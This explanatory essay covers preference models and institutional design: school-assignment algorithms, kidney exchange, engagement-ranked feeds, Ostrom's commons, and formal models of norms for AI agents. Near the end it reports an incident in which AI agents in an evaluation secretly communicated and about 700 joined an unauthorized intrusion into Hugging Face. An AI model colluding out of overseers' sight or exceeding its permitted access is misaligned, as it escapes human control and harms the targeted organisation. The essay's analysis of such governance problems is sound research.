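Behaviour in games carries over to life outside them to some extent. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe Brazilian fishers who catch shrimp in plastic traps. Larger holes let young shrimp escape, which preserves the stock for everyone but reduces the owner's catch. Fishers who were more patient and cooperative in experiments cut larger holes. In Ethiopia, groups of herders planted more trees if more of their members were conditional cooperators in a public goods game.

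The amounts people give in a game are much less reliable. In one experiment, people who said they had never donated to charity gave 65% of their money to one. Participants know that a researcher is watching, and they are usually spending money they have just received. Experiments are therefore better evidence of which of two rules produces more cooperation than of how much cooperation either rule would produce in a town.

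Experiments also can't easily show how institutions change people over time. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes compare learning new preferences to picking up an accent, which often happens early in life and takes years, but most experimental games last less than an hour. Members of lasting institutions also teach newcomers, revise the rules, and can appeal or leave, so researchers also study commons that people have managed for generations. Even in Haifa, Gneezy and Rustichini followed the parents for only four weeks after the fine ended, which was too short to find out whether new families who had never paid it would arrive on time.

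## Evidence from institutions in use

Economists have used preference models to design institutions that have run for years, including systems that assign school places and match kidney donors with patients. Fishers, herders and farmers built other long-running institutions without any formal model.

### School places in Boston

In a school choice system, parents rank schools, and the district gives some children priority at a school, for example because a sibling already attends it. The mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published an algorithm in 1962, called deferred acceptance, that can turn these rankings and priorities into an assignment. Suppose Hill, Lake and Park schools have one seat each, and three pupils apply:

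| Pupil | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | Hill | Lake | Park |
| Eli | Hill | Park | Lake |
| Farah | Lake | Hill | Park |

At Hill, Farah has the highest priority, followed by Eli and then Dina. At Lake, Dina has priority over Farah. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Everyone applies to their first choice. Dina and Eli both apply to Hill, so the algorithm holds the seat for Eli and rejects Dina. It holds the seat at Lake for Farah.
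2. Dina applies to Lake. She has priority over Farah, so she takes the seat and Farah loses it.
3. Farah applies to Hill and displaces Eli.
4. Eli applies to Park, which has a free seat. Everyone now has a place, and the assignments become final.

Dina gets Lake, Farah gets Hill and Eli gets Park. Every seat stays provisional until the end, so trying Hill first did not hurt Dina's chances at Lake.

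Boston's old system made each round's assignments final. With the same rankings, Eli would have taken Hill and Farah would have taken Lake in the first round, leaving Dina with Park, her last choice. She could have got Lake by pretending it was her favourite.

Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006), in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, showed that some Boston parents understood this and others did not. One parents' group advised its members to follow a popular first choice with a safe second one. At the Lyndon, a popular elementary school with 50 places, 151 families listed it first and only 45 listed it second. But 19% of the 15,135 pupils in the study put two oversubscribed schools at the top of their lists. This wasted their second choice, because oversubscribed schools always filled up in the first round. About 27% of these pupils got no place at any school they listed,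 and 63 of them would have got a place if they had left out their second choice.

The district's statistics overstated how many pupils got the school they most wanted. Between 77% and 86% got their stated first choice, but some of their families had given up on their real favourite and ranked another school first. When researchers reran the elementary school applications from 2001–02, the old system gave 77.9% of pupils their stated first choice and deferred acceptance gave 73.7%. The school committee still voted for deferred acceptance, to protect parents who strategised badly or not at all.

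The district had also considered top trading cycles, an algorithm that lets pupils trade their priorities, which a community taskforce had initially favoured. In the example, Dina and Farah would swap seats and both get their first choice, while Eli would still go to Park. But Dina would have a seat at Hill that Eli wanted and had a stronger claim to. Boston's superintendent thought that some priorities, such as those for siblings, apply to a particular child at a particular school and should not be traded. The theory could describe the choice between the algorithms, but the district had to decide what purpose its priorities should serve.

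Deferred acceptance has a drawback, since Dina and Farah would both rather swap. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth documented losses of this kind in New York's school match. People who had advised the district wrote the Boston study, which appeared a year after the vote. The study is good evidence of what was wrong with the old system, but it does not measure how much families gained from the new one.

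### Kidney exchange

A healthy person can live with one kidney and so can donate the other, but many patients have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible with them. Suppose Gita's husband can't donate to her but can donate to Hugo, and Hugo's sister can donate to Gita. In a kidney exchange, each donor gives a kidney to the other donor's intended recipient. Exchanges can also involve three or more patient-donor pairs.

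US law forbids paying for a kidney, even though the textbook remedy for a shortage is a higher price. According to VoxEU's *Understanding moral repugnance*, a 1984 act bans transferring organs for "valuable consideration", with penalties of up to $50,000 and five years in prison.

*Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (Roth, 2007) shows that the distaste behind bans on certain transactions is hard to predict from the features of the transaction. Many places ban dwarf tossing, but wife carrying has a world championship. When Roth wrote, women in Massachusetts and California could sell their eggs for fertilisation but could only donate them for research. People often accept a gift or a swap but object to the same transaction when money changes hands. For example, hospitals had carried out a few kidney swaps before economists became involved, and these had not aroused the repugnance that paying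 for kidneys does.

Because of the norm against buying organs, the economists had to arrange as many transplants as possible without payments. The norm also shaped the solution, because no court would force a donor to give up a kidney after his wife had received one from another donor. Hospitals have therefore generally scheduled all the operations in an exchange for the same time, which limits its size. A donor willing to give to a stranger can start a longer chain, in which each patient's donor gives to the next patient.

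NHS Blood and Transplant's *Kidney Activity* reports that 17 two-way and 21 three-way exchanges led to 97 of the United Kingdom's 907 living-donor transplants in 2023–24. Another 48 people donated without naming a recipient, which led to transplants for 102 patients. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Living Donor Kidney Transplantation 2024/25*, 91% of exchanged kidneys survive for five years, compared with 95% of those that donors give directly to a relative.

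Exchange plays a larger part in the United States. *Kidney Paired Donation (KPD) in Brazil* reports that exchange provided a fifth of living-donor kidney transplants in American adults in 2021, and half of those in sensitised patients, whose immune systems are likely to reject most kidneys. The National Kidney Registry, an American organisation, arranged 1,744 transplants in 2024, but not all were exchanges. The total also includes some direct donations, as well as vouchers that let someone donate now so that a relative can receive a kidney later (National Kidney Registry, 2024).

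Some of these patients would eventually have received a kidney from a deceased donor, so not every exchange added a transplant. Exchange has also not ended the shortage. *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* (Lentine, Smith and colleagues) records 27,660 American kidney transplants in 2024, while 143,982 adults were on the waiting list at some point in the year. People who favour paying donors can fairly point to that gap. But the exchanges show that a designer can achieve a lot with a simple model of what patients want, if the designer learns from outside the model which trades people will accept.

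### San Francisco's school lottery

In 2011 the San Francisco Unified School District introduced a school choice system that used a variant of top trading cycles. Families could rank as many schools as they liked. Elementary schools gave priority to siblings of current pupils, and then to children from the areas with the lowest test scores. The district wanted to reduce racial isolation, give children fair access to good schools and make the process transparent. Parents called the system "the lottery", although it used chance only to break ties.

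In *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) studied why the system disappointed the district. They interviewed 13 parents, read 12 online discussions and analysed 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017.

| What the model assumed about families | What families faced |
|---|---|
| They know which schools they prefer | There were 72 elementary programmes, and one parent compared the school tours to a full-time job |
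| They accept a result once they know how the rule works | None of the 13 parents felt they clearly understood the rule, and many parents thought it was mostly chance |
| They can all use the same options | A parent without a car could not take a kindergartner with special needs to a school three blocks uphill |
| They judge schools accurately | They relied on other parents' opinions, stereotypes, and test scores that partly reflect a school's wealth |

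Among disadvantaged children, who had priority because of where they lived, 96% got their first choice, the usual measure of success, compared with 58% of other applicants. But at the schools they enrolled in, an average of 45% of third-graders met the state's standard in English, compared with 57% at other children's schools. The priority still helped some of them, since the average at their neighbourhood schools was only 32%.

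An algorithm that assigns children to schools can satisfy every family's preferences and still leave the schools completely segregated. Suppose two schools have 100 seats each. A hundred rich families rank the school with higher test scores first, and a hundred poor families rank the other first because their children can walk to it. Every child gets their first choice, and no rich child shares a classroom with a poor one. In San Francisco, families' rankings differed by race and income in a similar way, though less starkly. By 2018 the school board had found that segregation had increased since the school choice system began, and that many schools were more segregated than their neighbourhoods.

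Robertson and colleagues also suggest that better-off families may have been gaming the system, because families without the neighbourhood priority listed an average of 11.6 schools and those with it listed 5.5. This is weak evidence, since listing more schools isn't dishonest and a family that is almost certain to get its first choice has little reason to list many. The researchers acknowledge that their sample included few low-income, Black or Hispanic families, so they can't fully explain why rankings differed so much between groups.

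*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) uses San Francisco to illustrate the problems of distributing public resources according to individual preferences. As designed, the district's school assignment algorithm ensured that pupils could not lose out by ranking schools honestly, and that no group of pupils could all gain by trading places. But the district's main goal was integration, which neither property guarantees.

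#### The replacement

In December 2018 the school board voted unanimously to develop a new system (SFUSD, 2018). In 2020 it approved a plan for families to choose among schools within a zone, but the district never put the plan into practice. The old system continued to give most families a school they wanted. KTVU's *SFUSD families learn school assignments in annual lottery* reported in March 2026 that 69% of families had got their first choice and 96% one of their top choices. Good overall results don't help the families who do badly, such as the mother in The San Francisco Standard's *SF's school lottery drives parents crazy* (2025) who listed nine schools and got the ninth.

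On 13 October 2026 the board voted to replace the lottery with a neighbourhood system. According to SFUSD (2026), every family would have a guaranteed place at a school near home and could still apply to citywide programmes, such as language schools. The board will hold its final vote on 13 April 2027, and the system would start with children who enrol for 2028–29. KALW's *The end of the San Francisco enrollment lottery* (2026) reports that the district still has to draw the boundaries and decide whether to keep siblings together. Most board members believe the plan will force the district to improve its poorest schools, but one parent, who takes two buses to get her child to a school outside her area, doubts that it will.

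The board's discussions show why a list of preferences was not enough to guide the district. SFUSD's *Study Session 1 Recap* (2026) reports that, at a meeting in August 2026, a commissioner observed that families in some neighbourhoods apply elsewhere because they prefer another school, while families in others want to escape a school that lacks what it needs. Both kinds of family may submit the same list. The district could help the first by adding seats at popular schools, and the second by hiring teachers and counsellors close to home.

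Preferences collected under one system may also be a poor guide to choices under another. San Francisco Public Press' *School board stalls on effort to address racial isolation* describes an earlier proposal to change the priorities. A board member who had helped write the proposal gave little weight to simulations of its effects, because parents might choose differently under new rules.

Nobody yet knows whether the neighbourhood system will work better. It should be more predictable, but San Francisco's neighbourhoods are segregated. District staff also told the board that assignment rules alone can do little to change the mix of pupils in schools.

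### Feeds ranked by engagement

A social media feed that ranks posts by engagement treats clicks and time spent as revealed preferences. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) checked whether these preferences match what users say they want. They recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed.

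Participants saw the tweets in random order. They reported whether they wanted to see more like each one, what emotions it expressed and how it made them feel. If a tweet was political, they also said how partisan it was, whether it was hostile to the side they opposed, and how they felt about that side after reading it. The table shows the differences between the engagement feed and the chronological one in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary.

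| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger that authors expressed | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the engagement feed overall, but it chose political tweets that they wanted less. Twitter's randomised tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with engagement ranking, so a company that looked only at usage would have missed the problem with political tweets.

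The researchers then built a third feed from the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, choosing the ten that the person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. It also contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore show them less from their opponents.

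A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without this side effect. The researchers had to add that goal themselves, because each user's answers were only about what that user wanted to see. Better information about preferences can fix a feed that doesn't show users what they want, but someone still has to decide how much the feed should also serve public debate.

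This test of stated preferences was exploratory and used very few tweets, half of which came from the engagement feed. A platform choosing from millions of tweets might find civil posts by political opponents that users would welcome. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and the audit measured only immediate reactions. Milli and colleagues note that experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which lasted up to three months, found no significant effect of ranking algorithms on hostility between political camps.

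### Commons that people govern themselves

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that herders who share a pasture will ruin it, because each gains from adding another animal while everyone shares the damage. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared that prediction with field studies of pastures, fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Many communities had avoided ruin for generations without private ownership or government control. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) also covers communities that failed.

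In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed villagers to send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as they could feed over the winter. The rule was simple to enforce because cows are easy to count and a supply of hay is hard to exaggerate. The official who enforced it could keep half of the fines.

In the 1970s, fishers at Alanya in Turkey ended fights over the best fishing spots by listing the spots and drawing lots for them each September. Each boat moved one spot east every day until January, then one spot west every day, so everyone got a turn at the best spots. Anyone who arrived for a turn at a good spot would immediately notice if someone else was cheating by fishing there, so the fishers needed no inspectors.

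To compare such different cases, Ostrom and her colleagues developed the Institutional Analysis and Development framework. An analyst starts with a situation in which people have to act, and asks who takes part, what positions they hold, what they can do, what they know, and how each result would benefit or harm them. The analyst then looks at how the situation is shaped by the physical resource, the community, and the rules people actually use, which may differ from the written ones. The framework also distinguishes everyday decisions, such as where to fish, from decisions about the rules and decisions about who may change them. It includes payoffs, as game theory does, but only as one part of the description. Ostrom later helped to develop a formal grammar for writing down the rules.

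Ostrom found eight features that long-lasting commons tended to share, which she called design principles:

1. It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people's benefits are in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Most of the people under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors watch the resource and its users, and either are users or answer to them.
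5. Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious violations.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government respects the users' right to organise.
8. In large systems, small groups handle local matters within larger ones.

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found that the evidence supported Elinor Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources well. They proposed splitting three of the principles in two because, for example, rules can suit the local climate without sharing costs fairly. In 2016 Jacopo Baggio and colleagues examined 69 cases of irrigation, fishing and forestry and found that the most important principles depended on the resource. Clear limits on who belongs mattered more for mobile resources such as tuna, while monitoring mattered more for stationary ones such as forests. Rules that suit local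 conditions, and benefits in proportion to contributions, were important everywhere.

These reviews rely on case studies by many researchers who used different methods. A principle that is associated with success also may not cause it. For example, people who trust each other may find it easier both to write good rules and to look after a forest. The principles also come from groups with a shared resource and a reason to stay, so they might not apply to a platform with a billion users.

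Ostrom's account of how communities succeed still assumes that people respond to what they expect to gain or lose from an action. *Governing the Commons* uses game theory to show how herders could agree on a contract and pay for its enforcement. In a 1998 article she called for a broader theory of rational choice, in which people have limited information, learn norms, care about their reputations and cooperate with those they trust. She changed how the model describes people and added the rules and the resource to it.

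### Where preference models have worked

Boston and San Francisco make the most informative comparison because both cities used systems that let families rank schools honestly without hurting their chances. The theorem guarantees this property, which Boston's officials wanted, but it does not guarantee the integrated schools that San Francisco's officials also wanted. San Francisco's system was a success by Boston's standard. The Boston study does not test whether Boston's new system would have produced integrated schools.

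Kidney exchange had several advantages over school assignment in San Francisco and tweet ranking on Twitter. A medical test can establish whether a kidney is compatible, and patients keep needing one until they receive it. Almost everyone involved agrees that more transplants are better. San Francisco's parents, by contrast, had to form their preferences while they compared schools, and other parents' opinions influenced them. Twitter users' clicks and answers gave different rankings of political tweets.

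Preference models therefore seem to work best for narrow allocation tasks in which people can tell the options apart, their preferences are stable, and those in charge agree on the goal.

The cases support this pattern only weakly. Kidney exchange meets all four conditions and engagement ranking fails most of them, so comparing the two cannot show which matters most. Researchers also did not choose their cases at random. Economists who helped design Boston's system and kidney exchange wrote leading accounts of both. Robertson and colleagues studied San Francisco's system after the city's board had voted to replace it. Ostrom's best-known commons attracted attention because they had lasted.

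School districts could provide a better test. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues list several that used versions of Boston's old system in 2006, including Denver, Cambridge and Tampa–St. Petersburg. Researchers could rate every such district on the four conditions before looking at its results, then compare those that changed their systems with those that did not.

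## Formal models that extend or replace preferences

School rankings in San Francisco and clicks on Twitter left out people's reasons for choosing and the rules of the institutions they were choosing in. Researchers have built formal models that include some of this information. Most add it to a utility function, but one group claims to do without utilities.

### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues propose a family of models. They call a representation of values or norms thick if it meets their three requirements for any model of value: it separates values from habits and fads, represents shared norms and roles, and extends to new situations. They compare this to a grammar, which rules out some strings of words without determining what people say.

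They want such a grammar because they distrust values-as-text as well as preferences. Suppose a constitution tells a chatbot to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The chatbot could give the answers, refuse, or explain the ideas without solving the problems, and each response is helpful in some sense. The text does not relate helpfulness to learning or honesty, so the developers cannot be sure which response they will get. Plain text also doesn't restrict what can be entered as a value. If a member of the public submits the slogan "Family Values", a system cannot tell whether it expresses party loyalty or a concern for children.

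Edelman and colleagues describe four ways to restrict what counts as a value or norm:

| Restriction | What it admits | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Topic or format | Things that are part of living well, such as friendship | "Acquiring wealth", when wealth is only a means to something else |
| Link to practice | Rules that a community accepts and applies | Trends that many people follow but nobody demands |
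| Fitness | Standards that hold up from many points of view, such as honesty | Preferences that suit one person at one moment |
| Improvement | Values that correct an error or omission in earlier ones | Changes that come only from pressure or drift |

For example, someone who feels torn between honesty and tact may settle on respect for the person she is talking to. This counts as an improvement because it explains when honesty or tact should come first. Under this restriction, the landlord's new concern for promises would count as learning if it corrected an oversight. But the organisers of the seminar that later changed his mind could say that he had been overlooking his own interests, so someone still has to judge what counts as an error.

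The proposal for thick models does not specify a decision rule, so each model in the family needs its own. One model represents a value as what a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice, and researchers have tried it with the public. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

### Inferring norms from behaviour

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) presents an algorithm that lets a newcomer infer a group's norms from what its members do, including what they pass up. In a Markov game, several agents act step by step in a shared world, and each action changes the world and may bring a reward. Oldenburg and Tan add norms, which are yes-or-no tests of whether an agent's behaviour so far breaks a rule. The newcomer assumes that everyone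 else pursues their own interests within one shared set of norms, so when self-interest does not explain what they do, it infers that a norm probably does.

Suppose the newcomer sees a farmer walk past ripe apples on a neighbour's land. Taking them would give the farmer a utility of 2, and walking past gives 0. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the farmer would walk past only 12% of the time if there were no norm. If a norm forbids taking the apples and breaking it reduces the farmer's utility by 4, taking them gives −2, and the farmer walks past 88% of the time. Walking past is therefore about 7.4 times as likely if the norm exists. If the newcomer initially gave the norm a 5% probability, one such observation raises it to 28%, two to 74%, and three to 95.5%.

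She then decides what to do herself by maximising

adjusted reward = reward − sum over norms of (probability that the norm holds × cost of breaking it).

If the apples are worth 2 to her as well, taking them is worth 2 − 0.28 × 4 = 0.88 after one observation and 2 − 0.955 × 4 = −1.82 after three, so by then she leaves them alone. The subtracted term has the same form as the penalty that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed for the robot and the vase. Oldenburg and Tan simplified the calculation in their simulations, where agents either obeyed every norm above a threshold probability, or drew a set of norms at random according to their probabilities and followed it for ten steps. Agents plan separately for obligations. When the river becomes dirty, for instance, an agent whose job is cleaning stops collecting apples until it has cleaned the river.

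In the main test, three experienced agents followed five norms, and a newcomer had 300 steps to find them among 68 candidates. It found 83% of the real norms. Earlier trial-and-error methods needed millions of steps. But only 32% of the norms the newcomer adopted were real. For example, it concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. The river never got that dirty, because an agent kept cleaning it. The newcomer also tended to miss the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner, because the farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed.

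Groups with these norms collected more apples and ruined fewer orchards than groups without them. When novices replaced agents that died, groups kept a ban on overpicking even if agents lived only 50 steps, but could forget obligations even if agents lived 600 steps. Agents that started without norms came to agree on some, but many of these were useless.

This is good evidence that an agent can learn norms quickly in a small world whose possible rules it already knows. The false norms would matter more in a real institution such as a court, where a clerk who invented two rules for every real one would turn away a lot of valid paperwork.

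### Estimating what people would agree to

An agent that has learned a rule also needs a way to identify exceptions to it. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) treats rules as shortcuts to agreements. Contractualists hold that the right principles are those the people concerned would agree to under fair conditions. Negotiating every decision would take too much time and effort, so Levine and colleagues want an AI system to choose among less demanding methods. It could bring the parties together, simulate their negotiation, ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or apply a stored rule.

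The system picks the method with the highest expected value of

(product of everyone's gains) − (cost of using the method).

The product of the parties' gains comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, and it favours agreements that benefit everyone. Gains of 3 and 3 give 9, while gains of 5 and 1 give 5.

One of Levine and colleagues' test situations involves a protected file on a shared drive whose owner cannot be reached. Suppose an AI assistant needs the file to finish a joint paper by tonight. If it follows the rule against opening other people's files, each author gains 1. Multiplying the gains and subtracting 0.1 for the effort of applying the rule gives a value of 1 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Simulating a negotiation takes an effort of 1, but shows that the owner would want her paper finished. Opening the file brings gains of 3 and 2, so the value is 3 × 2 − 1 = 5. If the file contained private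 notes instead, the negotiation would end with the file closed, and the assistant would have used more effort to reach the same result as the rule. The assistant has to guess which case it is in before simulating the negotiation, so Levine and colleagues tell it to consider how unusual the situation is and how much is at stake.

In a test of the idea, language models worked through 120 easy cases, where the usual rule gives the right answer, and 120 hard ones, where it does not, under different instructions. Models that reasoned from rules wrote little and did badly on the hard cases. Models that simulated a negotiation were almost always right but wrote the most. Models that first chose a method fell between the two in both accuracy and length. The instructions helped the smallest model most.

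However, the researchers wrote the cases and decided the correct answers themselves. For the hard cases, the correct answer was the one a simulated negotiation should reach. The near-perfect scores therefore show that the models could carry out the method, but not that a real owner would have accepted the result.

Another problem with the formula is that its recommendation depends on the units used to measure each person's utility. Suppose negotiation would raise the product from 1 to 1.5, but the formula subtracts 0.9 more for the computing time of negotiating than for that of applying the rule. The assistant then follows the rule. If we multiply one person's utilities by ten, her preferences stay the same, but negotiation now raises the product from 10 to 15, so the assistant negotiates. Nash's own solution does not depend on these units. The formula does because it subtracts an amount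 for computing time from the product, so someone has to decide how much computing time a unit of each person's utility is worth.

The method's main advantage is that it connects a rule with its purpose. Levine and colleagues describe a town with a ban on noise after 10 p.m. and a New Year's Eve party that every affected neighbour has agreed to. A police officer who knows only the ban would stop the party, but a system that treats the ban as a substitute for the neighbours' agreement could allow it.

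### Asking what a person like this would do

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), a group based mainly at Google DeepMind, depart most radically from utility theory. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, they hold that people mostly act by answering three questions in turn: What situation am I in? What is my role or identity in it? How would someone like me normally behave here? The group takes these questions from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen.

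In their formal model, the environment sends an actor a description of its situation in words. The actor adds relevant memories and its answers to the first two questions, and a language model continues the text. This continuation is the action, which the actor sends back to the environment. The environment gives no rewards.

Suppose Alice sees an apple and a banana, and remembers that she is hungry and likes apples. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she probably eats the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would have a stronger effect, and would come up in many other situations involving apples. The model can also account for the dinner guest who leaves the last apple, because that is what a polite guest does.

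Two years later, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) argued that this account makes rewards and preference relations unnecessary. The paper treats listing options, predicting their consequences and choosing the one with the highest expected value as a routine that people learn and use where their culture expects it. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect behaviour but argue that their theory explains the same facts more simply.

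They set out to explain why norms depend on context, are largely arbitrary, usually work automatically, sometimes change fast, and persist through expressed approval and disapproval. They do not report an experiment in which their theory succeeds and a utility model fails, so their case depends on the theory being simpler. Its simplicity is hard to judge because it assumes something like a large language model in each person's head. The modeller no longer has to choose utilities, but relies on whatever the language model learned from its training text.

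The Alice example also includes the statement that she likes apples, which is a preference in the ordinary sense. Such likes need not be complete or transitive, which is a real departure from utility theory, but they still help determine what people do.

A court considering a filing fee could use such a model to predict what a tenant in a deposit dispute would do. The prediction might be accurate, but the court could not trace it to a number and work out how large a fee would change her decision, as it could with the tenant's utilities.

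In their 2024 paper, Leibo and colleagues recommend fitting each AI system to its setting instead of looking for goals that everyone shares. The same language model could joke in a comedy-writing app and stay serious in a technical support app. This suits institutions well, because judges, clerks and litigants have different roles. But the theory describes what a community treats as appropriate, which they acknowledge can include harmful practices.

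### Three ways to decide in a prisoner's dilemma

Some models keep the payoffs but change the question people ask about them. In the earlier example, two people get 2 each if both keep a promise and 1 each if both break it. If only one breaks it, that person gets 3 and the other gets 0.

| Way of deciding | Question | Comparison | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | What is best for me, given what the other person does? | 3 is more than 2, and 1 is more than 0 | Break |
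| Universalisation | What would I want both of us to do? | 2 is more than 1 | Keep |
| Team reasoning | What is best for us, and what is my part in it? | A total of 4 is more than 3 or 2 | Keep |

Economists call the result of universalisation a Kantian equilibrium. *Peer-to-Peer Network* (2023) uses the idea to discourage free riding in file-sharing networks. *Solving social dilemmas by reasoning about expectations* (2021) describes team reasoning as a series of steps in which each member identifies with the team, works out which combination of actions is best for the team, and then does her part.

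Universalisation and team reasoning can lead to different choices. If a lone promise-breaker got 5 instead of 3, a team that added up payoffs would want one member to break the promise, for a total of 5 instead of 4. Someone who universalises would still keep the promise, because she compares only the cases where both people do the same thing.

Fehr and Schmidt's model of people who dislike inequality can also explain why someone keeps a promise. If the other person keeps his, breaking hers gives her 3 − 3β, which is less than the 2 she gets from keeping it when β is above 1/3. But if she expects him to break his promise, she breaks hers too, whereas someone who universalises keeps it and gets 0. In experiments, many people cooperate only if others do, which fits Fehr and Schmidt's model better than unconditional universalisation. Team reasoning can also fit this evidence, because a person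 may stop identifying with a team whose other members do not do their part.

*Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) cites experiments in which people often universalise when they judge whether an act is moral, but doubts that a general and practical definition of Kantian equilibrium exists. One difficulty is deciding what "the same action" means for people in different positions. Suppose Ana fishes for 8 hours a day and Ben for 4. If both halve their hours, Ana gives up 4 and Ben 2. If both halve only the hours beyond the first two, Ana gives up 3 and Ben 1. *Moral Geometry* (2026) proves that a player who universalises can gain by choosing the scale of measurement strategically. An institution that relied on universalisation would therefore need a rule for measuring people's contributions.

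### A grammar for rules

Models that learn or apply rules also need a way to write them down. In 1995 Ostrom and the political scientist Sue Crawford proposed a grammar that divides a rule into five parts. It works for Törbel's rule about cows and for a norm from Oldenburg and Tan's simulation:

| Part | Törbel | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes: who the rule is for | Villagers | Agents in the cleaner role |
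| Deontic: must, may or must not | Must not | Must |
| Aim: the act | Send more cows to the summer pasture than they can feed over the winter | Clean the river |
| Conditions: when and where | Every summer | Within 20 steps of finding it more than 30% dirty |
| Or else: the penalty | Pay a fine | None |

A statement with all five parts is a rule. Without the penalty, it is a norm, like the one the agents in the simulation have about the river. Without the "must" as well, it only describes a shared strategy. The grammar helps an analyst notice what is missing, such as who collects the fine. In 2013 Christopher Frantz and colleagues extended the grammar so that the penalty can be another full rule, with its own penalty for officials who fail to enforce it. Crawford and Ostrom also kept utilities, and showed how to add the force of "must" to the payoffs in a game.

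The grammar suits normative multi-agent systems, in which programs have to follow explicit rules. According to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), designers of such systems usually wrote norms in deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, whereas agents built on language models get their norms from instructions and training. A program can check a formal rule reliably once someone has defined its terms, but defining them can take most of the effort. For example, a judge must step aside when the public might doubt her impartiality. The grammar classes the "when" clause as a condition, but a program also needs to recognise when that condition holds.

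Rules can also conflict. Constant, Albarracin and Friston (2025), in *Normative active inference*, simulate a self-driving car that may have to cross a solid line to let an emergency vehicle pass. They give the car a different preference ranking for each legal context. The car normally prefers to stay in its lane, but prefers to give way once it infers that an emergency vehicle needs the road. It then picks the plan whose expected results best match the ranking for that context and leave it least uncertain. Constant and colleagues describe their simulation of a single driving scenario as a proof of principle. Their approach keeps preferences and makes them depend on the law, but someone has to supply a ranking for every context.

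### What assistance makes possible

Capability models measure a person's situation by what she is able to do and be, not by how satisfied she is. The approach comes from Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Suppose two people spend the evening at home and both say they are content. One could have gone out with friends, but the other has lost touch with all of hers, so their capabilities differ.

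Alex London and Hoda Heidari apply this idea to AI in a formal account that, as Edelman and colleagues explain, separates trivial benefits from help that advances a person's plans for her life. The account would give us reason to criticise the AI companion whose contented user no longer wants to see her friends, if she has also lost the ability to make or keep them.

In 2020 Yuqing Du and colleagues built an assistant that tries to increase a person's influence over what happens next, without first inferring her goal. They found that it helped people land a simulated spacecraft. The assistant still maximises a number, but the number measures the person's control instead of her preferences.

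Sets of capabilities are easy to compare when one contains the other. Someone who can work and see friends has more capabilities than someone who can only work. But if a new job would let the first person travel and leave her no time for friends, we need to weigh travel against seeing friends, which brings back a ranking. Sen left the choice of capabilities to public discussion, while Nussbaum drew up a list of ten.

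### Principles for institutions of AI agents

The models above mainly describe how one agent should decide. In November 2026, Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, shifted attention to the rules that govern many agents together. He begins with an incident from July 2026, in which about 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation were supposed to work separately but found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face. Törnberg draws on Ostrom and on research into how scientific communities correct their mistakes, and proposes seven principles:

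| Principle | How it could work for AI agents that do research |
|---|---|
| Agents that use shared resources contribute to them | An operator must review papers in order to submit them |
| Those with authority answer for their decisions | Editors record their reasons, and authors can appeal |
| Separate bodies do jobs that need different standards | Reviewers check whether a paper is sound, and others decide how much attention it deserves |
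| Judgements stay diverse and independent | Reviewers use different AI models and do not see each other's reports at first |
| Criticism leads to correction | The journal rewards replications and marks findings that later fail |
| People set the goals, and agents choose the methods | People decide on research priorities and acceptable risks |
| The institution learns from its results | Researchers compare rules and revise them |

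Following Ostrom, Törnberg separates everyday rules from decisions about who may change them. People must keep control of the goals and answer to those affected.

The principles include no decision formula, but they still rely on predictions about incentives. Suppose each paper requires three review credits, so an operator who submits 100 papers must provide 300 reviews. If a careless review earns as much credit as a careful one and takes a tenth of the effort, a utility model predicts careless reviews. Törnberg expects this problem and suggests reviewing the reviews.

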